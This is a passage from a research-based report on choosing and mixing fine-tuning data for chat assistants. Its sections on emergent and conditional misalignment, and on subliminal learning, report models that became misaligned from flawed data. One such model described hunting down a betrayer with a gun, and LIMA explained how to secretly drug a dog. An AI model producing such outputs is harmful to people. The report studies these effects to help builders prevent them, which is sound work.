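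Every group had the same total number of tokens, but judging by these medians, the high-ratio groups had roughly 10 to 14 times as many answer tokens. Necula and colleagues say the answer provides the strongest training signal, so their result may mainly show that a model learns more when it trains on more answer tokens. That would be little help in judging which of two full-length chat answers is better.

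The evidence on the quality of the models' own answers is weaker. Claude Sonnet 5 scored answers to 100 questions at each stage of training, and the scores of the three groups overlapped heavily. Each run also used only one random seed. Necula and colleagues advise against using any one measure as a universal filter, because a short answer can be correct and useful. If the question were whether Lisbon is in Spain, for example, a filter based on this ratio would rank "No, it's in Portugal" below a three-paragraph answer.

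### Perplexity and topic

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* that topical similarity to the intended use was a poor guide for choosing training data. They fine-tuned twelve base models of around 7 billion parameters on ten English datasets, producing 1,059 models. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model generally led to larger gains on benchmarks. Similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark correlated only weakly with the gains (0.112), and the correlation was not statistically significant.

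Topic still mattered in obvious cases, since mathematics data helped with mathematics and code data with code. The study also compared only ten datasets, each as a whole. Alpaca and UltraChat, which contain ordinary assistant answers, improved most results, while FLAN made most of them worse. Low perplexity may partly have reflected which datasets had complete, conventional answers.

Harada and colleagues' result therefore supports choosing one collection over another, but it is weak evidence for keeping only the lowest-perplexity examples within a collection. Such a filter could keep vague answers like "That depends on whether renting or buying suits you", which are very easy to predict. Perplexity alone was also a poor guide in the earlier comparison of teachers.

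Selecting examples by perplexity can also favor irrelevant features of the text. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examined methods that choose the reasoning to which a model assigns the highest probability. The chosen answers averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones 15,400. Yet longer answers had higher average probabilities overall, so total length couldn't explain the choice. The paper attributes the bias to the length of individual reasoning steps.

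Necula and colleagues judged training by perplexity, measuring how well the trained model predicted new answers. They cite Harada and colleagues in support, but that study measured how predictable the training data were before training. Neither measurement shows which model people would prefer.

### How an LLM judge selects for length and style

A score threshold can change the mix of answer lengths in a dataset as well as the mix of tasks. If an LLM judge passes long answers more often than equally good short ones, a model trained on the filtered data will tend to write longer answers. If the same judge then grades that model, its bias toward longer answers will raise the grade, and the filter will seem to have worked.

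Some judges are biased towards longer answers and others towards shorter ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three of them, including a Llama model, preferred the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the short answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the long one. *H-MSAE* (2026) notes that DEITA's quality scorer can give shorter examples higher scores, so a builder can't assume that filtering will always make answers longer.

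LLM judges favor the style of model-written answers, so applying a single score threshold to a mix of human and model answers may also remove much of the human writing that the builder paid for.

High scores also don't guarantee useful training data. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), training on ten clean, high-scoring answers raised a model's average judge score from 8.06 to about 8.85. High-scoring answers with deliberately added biased content helped much less. In the same study, judges with a detailed rubric did not consistently favor longer answers.

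LLM rankings can agree closely with people's when the criteria are clear. In *RECAST* (2025), four models ranked four answers to each prompt for accuracy, clarity, conciseness, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the best combined ranking matched the human experts' choice 95.7% of the time. This suggests having an LLM judge choose among answers to the same prompt, so that a preference for certain topics can't affect the result. The experts used the same criteria as the models, however, so the study doesn't show that ordinary users would agree.

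A builder can also limit how far scoring changes the balance of lengths. *H-MSAE* sorts examples into groups by length and caps the number taken from each, much as TuluTalk's builders relaxed their thresholds for underrepresented tasks. Each cap is proportional to the group's average length raised to a power τ. With invented groups averaging 100, 400 and 900 tokens and a target of 1,000 examples, the caps are:

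| τ | 100-token group | 400-token group | 900-token group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 333 | 500 |

The scores then decide only which examples to take within each group.

### Emergent misalignment

Some harm comes from the combined effect of many examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broad misbehavior caused by narrow, flawed training data is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the change must be a shift in behavior rather than a general loss of ability, which fine-tuning can also cause.

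In one example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

The effect is real but depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open-weight models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs. The questions also affect the measured rate. In the original study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

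Training on harmless data can produce misalignment rates similar to those from harmful data. *Position* (2026) reports that after training on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, 54 of a model's 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned. Another study had found a rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. A test of a suspect dataset should therefore include a second model trained on similar but sound data for comparison.

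In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. This helps a developer who wants the narrow skill, but one whose dataset contains bad answers by accident would do better to remove them. Subjects such as health should come first, since flawed medical and security data had a stronger effect than code in work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite.

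Adding good data corrects misalignment less reliably than it first seemed to. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, found that further training on small amounts of harmless data could reverse misalignment caused by bad data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, then showed that a model retrained this way can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad data.

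In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat data gave a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o looked almost entirely safe on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system message told it to format them as Python strings. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not remove the problem either. So if a builder discovers a bad batch after training, the safety test should include prompts that share the batch's subject and format.

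### Subliminal learning

A teacher model can also pass on traits through data that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and train a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favorite animal.

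The original experiments also used code and written reasoning, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a favorite animal paraphrased unrelated text, and strict checks confirmed that the meaning hadn't changed. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. When the text contradicted the teacher's preference, the increase was still 18.1 points.

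Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) found that it requires neither LoRA nor a teacher and student with the same starting weights or architecture. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. The strength of the effect also depended on the trait and the task.

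*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model. Builders often choose this arrangement for good reasons, as Reflection AI did when it generated data with earlier versions of Beam. Most of these experiments tested preferences for particular animals, so it is uncertain how readily more serious faults spread through carefully checked chat data.

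Removing examples that mention a trait won't reliably stop the trained model from picking it up. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests recording which model wrote each example and testing that model directly. If one of these models turns out to be sycophantic, the dataset builder can find and replace everything it wrote, including answers that look fine.

### Forecasting harm before training

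In October 2026, Anthropic reported that harmful training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A month earlier, in *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system could predict such harm from a dataset before training. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy, the system estimates the probability that training will clearly increase that failure.

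To find out what really happened, they trained 17 models on various datasets and gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure. In one question, a user asks for approval of a plan to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four replies enthusiastically agrees. The forecast combines four signals:

| Signal | Source |
|---|---|
| How often this failure appeared after earlier training runs | Past results |
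| How coherently the data encourages this failure | An LLM's rating after another LLM has examined the dataset |
| How broadly the data encourages misbehavior | The highest such rating for any failure |
| How often the model already fails | The multiple-choice questions, before training |

A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learned how much weight to give each signal. On datasets and stronger models that it hadn't seen, the system had an AUROC of 0.801. This is the probability that it gave a higher forecast to a random case in which the failure appeared than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. Leading LLMs scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly for a forecast.

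Builders need to compare datasets. Past results alone scored 0.713, but they are the same for every dataset, so a builder can't use them to tell which of two datasets is more likely to cause sycophancy. When datasets were compared on the same failure, past results scored exactly 0.5 and the full system scored 0.79.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public set of model-written conversations. All had passed OpenAI's moderation filter. An LLM removed 244 that seemed to encourage the predicted failures. These are the average increases in misaligned choices after training, in percentage points:

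| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models on the multiple-choice questions, but for GPT-4.1, removing conversations at random helped more. Chen and colleagues consider a half-point change too small to matter for behavior, and only Qwen's improvement was clearly larger than that. Filtering was more useful when the data contained more harmful examples. After they replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen and 59% on Nemotron.

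The benefit of filtering was unclear in open conversation. Another model held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and a judge scored how concerning their behavior was, from 1 to 10. Training on the unfiltered data raised the average score by 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the filtered data, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the filtered version did slightly worse, at 0.31 compared with 0.26. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to read the suspect conversations, but it is hard to justify deleting a quarter of a dataset based on the forecast alone.

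## How many examples to use and in what proportions

After filtering, the builder has to decide how many examples to train on and how many of each kind. LIMA, an assistant trained on 1,000 examples in 2023, persuaded many people that a very small number could be enough. Later work suggests that this is roughly true for tone and format, but that skills such as mathematics keep improving with more data.

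### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, collected 750 examples from websites, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an academic collection:

| Source | Examples | Average answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 |
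| Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 |

LIMA took highly rated questions and their top answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It excluded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. Reddit examples were chosen by hand because upvotes there often reward jokes. The answers that LIMA's team wrote themselves have a uniform tone and often acknowledge the question before answering it. Going by the averages in the table, wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but about half of the answer tokens.

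LIMA is Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on this set. Crowd workers compared its answers with other assistants' on 300 prompts, and preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time, Claude's 54% and Bard's 42%. All three won more often than LIMA did, and the paper's best-known figure, that LIMA matched or beat GPT-4 in 43% of cases, includes ties. LIMA did beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

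The test suited LIMA's training data unusually well. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups had a lot of contact and shared some assumptions. LIMA was also weaker on safety, for which it had only 13 training examples, and it answered 6 of 10 malicious prompts safely. When a user wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog without anyone noticing, it recommended a medicine and explained how to give it.

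### LIMA's tests of diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets to find out why so few examples worked. They had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do varied prompts help? | 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange or from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question | Stack Exchange scored clearly higher |
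| Do better answers help? | 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtered or unfiltered | Filtered scored 0.5 points higher |
| Do more examples help? | Up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples | No improvement |

The diversity test is the least conclusive, since wikiHow's answers are also more than three times as long. The quantity test added examples from only one source, so it is weak evidence that more data doesn't help, though it is often quoted as showing this. Zhou and colleagues conclude that quantity has to come with more varied prompts. The LLM judge rated helpfulness, so it could also have missed gains in accuracy.

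Adding a few examples of a format missing from the dataset can improve a model considerably. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 multi-turn dialogues and retrained the model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Builders who find that their dataset lacks a format can therefore try adding a few dozen examples before commissioning thousands.

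### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came mainly from chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising, roughly according to a power law:

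$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for example, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.19, so a score of 30% would rise to 36%, and to 42% after a second doubling. The curve has to flatten eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.

Their error analysis supports part of the hypothesis. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting mistakes in the mathematics and multi-step answers, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more.

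They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task. GPT-4o then chose between the answers:

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | LIMA answer preferred | Task answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics questions, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time. Someone who used such a judge's win rate to choose a dataset's size could stop at 1,000 chat examples without noticing that the model can't do arithmetic.

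Models that reason at length fit the hypothesis less well than ordinary assistants. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model write answers and checked whether smaller models would have chosen the same token at each position. Disagreement between an ordinary assistant and its base model fell as the answer went on, but disagreement between the reasoning model and small non-reasoning models fell to about 20% and then rose to about 30%. A small reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less, so size doesn't explain the difference. However, many of the tokens on which the models differed were words like "wait" and "perhaps" at the start of a sentence, which are partly a matter of style.

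### Measuring the shortest program that adapts a model

The two sides of this argument were partly using different definitions, since the original hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as an ability or how good the model has to be. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measurable version. They define the complexity of a task, given a pretrained model, as

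$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

T is the task, δ is the required score, θ is the model's weights, and P is a program that can use those weights. The complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the required score. The hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it.

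To adapt the model, a program may contain a prompt, a small set of added weights, or compressed training examples with instructions to train on them. Everything in the program counts toward its length, except standard software libraries and the model itself.

In the best-known result, a 151-kilobyte program brought OLMo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K. A 545-byte program had already brought it to 72.2%, so gaining the last 6 points took a program about 275 times as large. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, the score kept rising until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

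This answers Raghavendra and colleagues' objection without denying their results. Reaching a modest score can take very little information, while reaching a higher score on the same task takes far more, so scores can keep rising with more data even if the first large gain takes little data. The remaining disagreement is about which score is good enough, which depends on what the builder wants the model for.

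The 151-kilobyte result doesn't mean that any 1,000 examples will do. It is defined by the shortest program that works, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings to find good ones. Their figure leaves out the data and computing time spent on that search. A builder who picks 1,000 examples at random gets a typical program rather than the best one.

The result also applies to one task at a time. The training examples came from MetaMath, which expands GSM8K's training set, so they closely matched the test. A general assistant must also handle letters, recipes, code and medical questions, but the main experiments covered only mathematics, translation and instruction following.

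A language model can also compress a substantial amount of text into 151 kilobytes. The compression method stores each token in about as many bits as the model's base-2 loss on that token. If the loss averaged 1.6 bits per token, a figure invented for illustration, 151 kilobytes would hold about 750,000 tokens, the size of LIMA's whole dataset.

### Choosing examples or drawing them at random

If a builder can use only part of a large pool, a random sample is surprisingly hard to beat. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared selection methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples assembled for Tülu 2, a predecessor of Tülu 3. Earlier studies had typically chosen about 10,000 examples from one or two hundred thousand. Here are some of the results of selecting 326,000 examples to train Llama 2 7B:

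| Method | Average of seven tests | AlpacaEval (LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following difficulty | 35.7 | 57.4 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 |
| Random | 44.5 | 33.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Tülu 2's human-chosen mixture | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 |

Most of the automatic methods did worse than balanced random sampling, which draws equally from every source. Selecting by instruction-following difficulty had the lowest average score but beat RDS+ by 12 points on AlpacaEval, so the choice of method again depends on whether the builder puts more trust in AlpacaEval's judge or the other tests.

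RDS+ compares each candidate example with a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions that resemble the intended use. It represents each text as an average of the model's internal states, weighted by position, and measures how closely two averages point in the same direction. It then cycles through the sample questions, and for each one it adds the closest example not yet chosen. Models trained on 326,000 examples selected this way, about 6% of the pool, scored about the same as models trained on the whole pool, and those trained on over a million scored higher. When the computing time needed to compare all the candidates is included, RDS+ was worthwhile only for selecting about 326,000 examples or more.

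RDS+ had an advantage over random sampling because its sample questions came from the same benchmarks as the tests. When Ivison and colleagues used WildChat questions instead, the average for RDS+ fell to 47.8, barely above balanced random sampling. With Arena-Hard questions, it was 50.4. But when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on data selected from a newer pool, assembled for Tülu 3, Arena-Hard questions gave an average of 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random sampling. The Arena-Hard selection had the best AlpacaEval score, 84.5, while its scores on several other tests fell sharply. Sample questions should therefore cover everything the model has to do, including tasks that people rarely ask about in chat.

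On that second pool, balanced random sampling also beat the official Tülu 3 mixture, 74.7 to 73.3, although the official mixture took a lot of work to choose. A builder can't know whether a carefully chosen mixture is better than a random one without training on both.

Most of the later evidence points the same way:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model on 15,607 reasoning examples with the highest scores for structure. It averaged 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a random 15,607 and 69.5 for all 62,562. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than 2 points.
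- *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of choosing examples by difficulty. Random sampling was consistently competitive and often the best, and accuracy usually stopped rising by the time half the data was in use. The paper argues for covering the range of examples instead of looking for difficult ones.
- *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) chose between 500 and 10,000 examples for particular tasks. Random sampling often lost when the number was small, but was a strong competitor on one coding test when it was larger.

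*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* also shows how easy it is to mistake a difference in data source for an effect of dataset size. Among earlier versions of its dataset, the smaller ones seemed better, but they came from different collections. The apparent benefit disappeared when all the examples came from the same pool.

The main counterexample is *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), in which models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every evaluation. It selects examples that, when included in a prompt, make a varied set of hard tasks easier for the model. However, one of the datasets was Alpaca-GPT4, which contains a lot of repetition that selection could remove. Beating the full dataset is also an easier test than beating a random 10% of it.

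These results suggest that it is reasonable to first remove broken, duplicate and harmful examples, then train a model on a balanced random sample of the rest and use it as the baseline. Selection is most promising when the budget is small and the target is narrow, such as 1,000 examples for answering questions about insurance claims.

### More examples or better ones

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) found that adding examples helped coding agents far more than selecting them. Each example was a record of an agent trying to fix a software fault, and the successful records averaged 64 assistant messages. Han scored the successful records on traits such as how often the agent repeated an action that had just failed, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on either the top-scoring records or random ones.

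Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 records reduced the loss on unseen records by about 12.7%. Choosing the top-scoring records instead of random ones changed the loss by less than 1% at either size. At 2,000 records, this selection reduced the loss by 3.6%, and Han suggests that selection may matter more in larger datasets.

The full results make that sign look doubtful. The 3.6% comes from a test on records with high scores, which naturally resemble the top-scoring training data. Han also tested the models on random and low-scoring records:

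| Training records | Loss, high-scoring test | Loss, random test | Loss, low-scoring test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random | 0.474 | 0.488 | 0.523 |
| 500 top-scoring | 0.470 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| 2,000 random | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.419 |
| 2,000 top-scoring | 0.373 | 0.394 | 0.427 |

On random records, selection made no difference even with 2,000 examples, and on low-scoring records it made the model slightly worse. The model became better at predicting the kind of record Han selected, which is worthwhile only if those records show better work.

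Loss also doesn't measure human preference or success at the task. Han used it because models of this size fix only about 1% of the faults in the standard benchmark, too few to compare datasets by. As a check, Han compared four models' first actions with the recorded ones, and the models with lower loss came closer. But four models are very few, and imitating the first action is easier than fixing the fault. LIMA's results are a reason not to rely on loss for chat. As its training continued, perplexity on unseen answers got worse while the quality of its own answers got better, so Zhou and colleagues chose among versions of the model by hand.

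Another problem is that more examples usually mean more training. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) points out that a model trained once through each dataset gets more updates from a larger one, so improvement with dataset size may come partly from the extra updates. The same applies to Han's result. With two passes through the data in batches of eight, 500 records gave 125 updates and 1,000 gave 250. Four passes through the 500 records would also have given 250 updates, and would have shown how much of the 12.7% came from new examples.

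A builder can run that comparison cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pool has 8,000 examples:

| Examples | Passes | Updates (batches of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 250 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 250 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 250 |

If people like the three resulting models equally well and their accuracy is the same, more examples of the same kind probably aren't worth buying, but they probably are if accuracy is still rising at 8,000 examples. The answer can differ by topic, so it helps to look at the results for each kind of request separately.

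Once a model has learned what it can from a teacher's answers, training it to imitate more of them can even make it worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on reasoning by Qwen3 32B hurt its reasoning model, but that the same answers were useful in preference tuning when each was paired with a much worse one.

### Examples and tokens in Beam's mixture

As with Rufus-Air, Beam's proportions look very different when counted in examples and in tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the SFT mixture for the teacher model responsible for conduct toward users, by examples and by tokens. Dividing the second share by the first gives the average length of each kind of example relative to the whole mixture:

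| Data | Share of examples | Share of tokens | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, science and terminal use, shared with the other teacher | 57.96% | 56.18% | 0.97 |
| Collaboration with users and tool use | 17.33% | 9.99% | 0.58 |
| Multi-turn conversations | 15.10% | 24.53% | 1.62 |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% | 2.26 |
| Multi-turn instruction following | 2.83% | 0.51% | 0.18 |
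| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% | 0.11 |
| Knowledge calibration (when to decline) | 0.91% | 0.03% | 0.03 |
| Model identity | 0.48% | 0.01% | 0.02 |

The multi-turn conversations are on average 1.6 times as long as a typical example, and the calibration examples are about one-thirtieth as long as a typical example. One conversation therefore has about as many tokens as 49 calibration examples.

If every token in the table counted equally toward the loss, calibration examples would get 0.03% of the weight, even though they make up 0.91% of the dataset's examples. Some training code instead averages the loss within each example first, which would give them a weight of 0.91%. The same dataset can thus give a behavior thirty times as much weight under one setting as under another, so dataset builders should check which one their software uses.

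The token shares are only a rough guide to the training signal. They include prompts as well as answers, and trainers usually mask prompts from the loss. Beam's long-document tasks have inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, so most of their 8.56% may not count toward the loss. The model also learns more from some tokens than others. In a long conversation, it already predicts most words well and learns little from them. In a short answer such as "I don't know who designed that bridge", the first few words determine whether the model declines or guesses, and a model that tends to guess will have a high loss on them.

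A builder who thinks a behavior with short examples has too little weight can repeat those examples. Repeating Beam's calibration data ten times would raise its share of tokens to about 0.3% and its share of examples to 8.4%, but the model might memorize the repeated questions. Writing new examples of the same behavior is safer, and short ones take little work to generate.

Very small shares made sense for Beam because reinforcement learning could amplify the behavior later. Reflection AI estimated how fast reinforcement learning changes a behavior with the equation

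$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

L is the log-odds of the behavior, π is the share of answers that show it, g is how much more reward those answers get than the others, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. π(1−π) is about 0.01 for a behavior in 1% of answers and 0.09 for one in 10%, so for the same g, the log-odds of the second rise about nine times as fast at first. A related equation for the rewards themselves predicted the gains in 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. A builder who stops after SFT has no later stage to amplify a rare behavior, so they will probably need a larger share of examples that show it.

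More than half of Beam's mixture is coding, science and terminal work, partly because sharing that data made it faster to merge this teacher with the one for technical skills. Someone building an assistant for writing letters and planning trips has no reason to copy that proportion.

### Test runs for OLMo 3's Dolci data

The Allen Institute for AI set the contents of its Dolci datasets with small test runs. For the ordinary assistant, OLMo 3 Instruct, it started from a base mix of 100,000 examples. It then trained a separate model on the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples of one further kind, and compared the scores:

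| Training data | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval (LLM judge) | Instruction following (IFEval) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 | 29.0 |
| + WildChat | 32.2 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 | 30.9 |
| + Precise instructions | 42.2 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 | 30.7 |
| + Mathematics | 39.7 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 | 29.3 |
| + Code | 28.2 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 57.3 | 28.7 |
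| + Safety | 28.2 | 14.0 | 6.8 | 56.0 | 27.0 |

Almost every addition raised some scores and lowered others. Only the WildChat data clearly raised the judge's preference, and it did not lower the mathematics or code scores. The precise instructions raised IFEval by 12 points but cut the code score by more than a third.

The average would be a bad way to choose among these. Safety data has the lowest average, but none of the eight tests measures safety, so the table shows its cost and not its benefit. The team kept at least some of every kind, since each one had helped on at least one test. These are the final shares of examples, grouped from the published counts, with the reasoning model OLMo 3 Think (the 7-billion-parameter version) for comparison:

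| Data | Dolci Instruct | Dolci Think |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (WildChat and OpenAssistant) | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| Precise instructions | 6.4% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics and science | 17.4% | 42.2% |
| Coding | 15.3% | 29.5% |
| Logic puzzles and checkable reasoning | 21.9% | None |
| Tool use | 10.6% | None |
| Safety | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Multilingual | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Other | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Both datasets have more than two million examples, but fewer different prompts. The largest source in Dolci Think has 752,997 mathematics examples but about 47,000 different prompts, because each prompt appears 16 times with different answers. LIMA's results suggest that a builder should track both the number of examples and the number of different prompts. One source in Dolci Instruct has only 69 "hardcoded" examples.

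Some of the gains in the test runs may come from extra training rather than the new mix, because adding 100,000 examples to the original 100,000 doubles the amount of training. Other builders could measure this effect by adding 100,000 more examples of the base mix instead. The runs also used the older OLMo 2, while the final Instruct model started from OLMo 3 Think's SFT version. Changing the starting model alone raised the average on a similar set of tests from 44.5 to 47.8, more than any single addition in the table did.

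### Setting shares with test runs

A builder with less computing power can use the same approach on a smaller scale. Suppose the base mix has 10,000 examples and 2 million answer tokens. For each test run, the builder replaces a random tenth of the tokens with the same number from one new source. The amount of training stays the same, so any difference in results comes from the swap. If a source helps, a second run that replaces a fifth of the tokens shows whether more of it helps further.

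Small differences between runs usually mean nothing. The OLMo 3 team repeated its evaluations of 14 models three times each, and found an average standard deviation of 1.2 points for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval and 0.2 for MMLU. The difference between two results varies more than either one, by a factor of √2. On AlpacaEval, a gap between two models therefore has to reach about

$$2\times\sqrt{2}\times 1.2\approx 3.4$$

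points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. WildChat's gain of 13.4 points easily passes, and the safety data's gain of 1 point doesn't. Training a model again on the same data adds further variation, which these figures leave out.

When many mixtures are tried and the best one is kept, its score is often partly due to luck. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried 25 data recipes in one run, most of them chosen at random. The best score so far rose to 41.17 by the eleventh step, but scores varied widely, with large drops right after apparently strong results. Retraining a model on the winning mixture and testing it on questions not used to choose that mixture gives a fairer estimate.

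Runs that change one source at a time also can't show how sources affect one another. Precise instructions and safety data each cut OLMo's code score by about nine points, but the table doesn't show whether using both would cut it by eighteen, or whether adding code data would restore it. So the team also ran several rounds of tests on combined mixtures.

The right share of dialogues can also change with the size of the dataset. LIMA's 30 dialogues were 2.9% of its examples. In a dataset of a million examples, 2.9% would be 29,000 dialogues, which may be far more than the model needs to learn the format, while 30 might have no visible effect. A builder who scales up from a small test should try a few amounts in between.

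To train how its model behaves toward users, Reflection AI used short training runs and had people evaluate the results regularly, so that it could adjust the balance between principles such as accuracy and helpfulness. This is a good approach for anyone who cares about human preferences, because standard benchmarks would show most of the harm from adding warm or conversational data but little of the benefit.

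## Measuring whether people prefer the trained model

To test a dataset, a builder can train two copies of the same base model, one on the new data and one on the data it would replace, and ask people which model's answers they prefer. The preference can be attributed to the data only if everything else is the same, including the training settings and chat format.

The datasets should also match in size, measured by either examples or answer tokens. If the new answers are three times as long, an equal number of examples contains three times as many answer tokens. Matching examples shows which dataset produces the preferred model for the same number of answers, and matching tokens shows which does so for the same amount of text. Builders should state which measure they matched when they publish a result.

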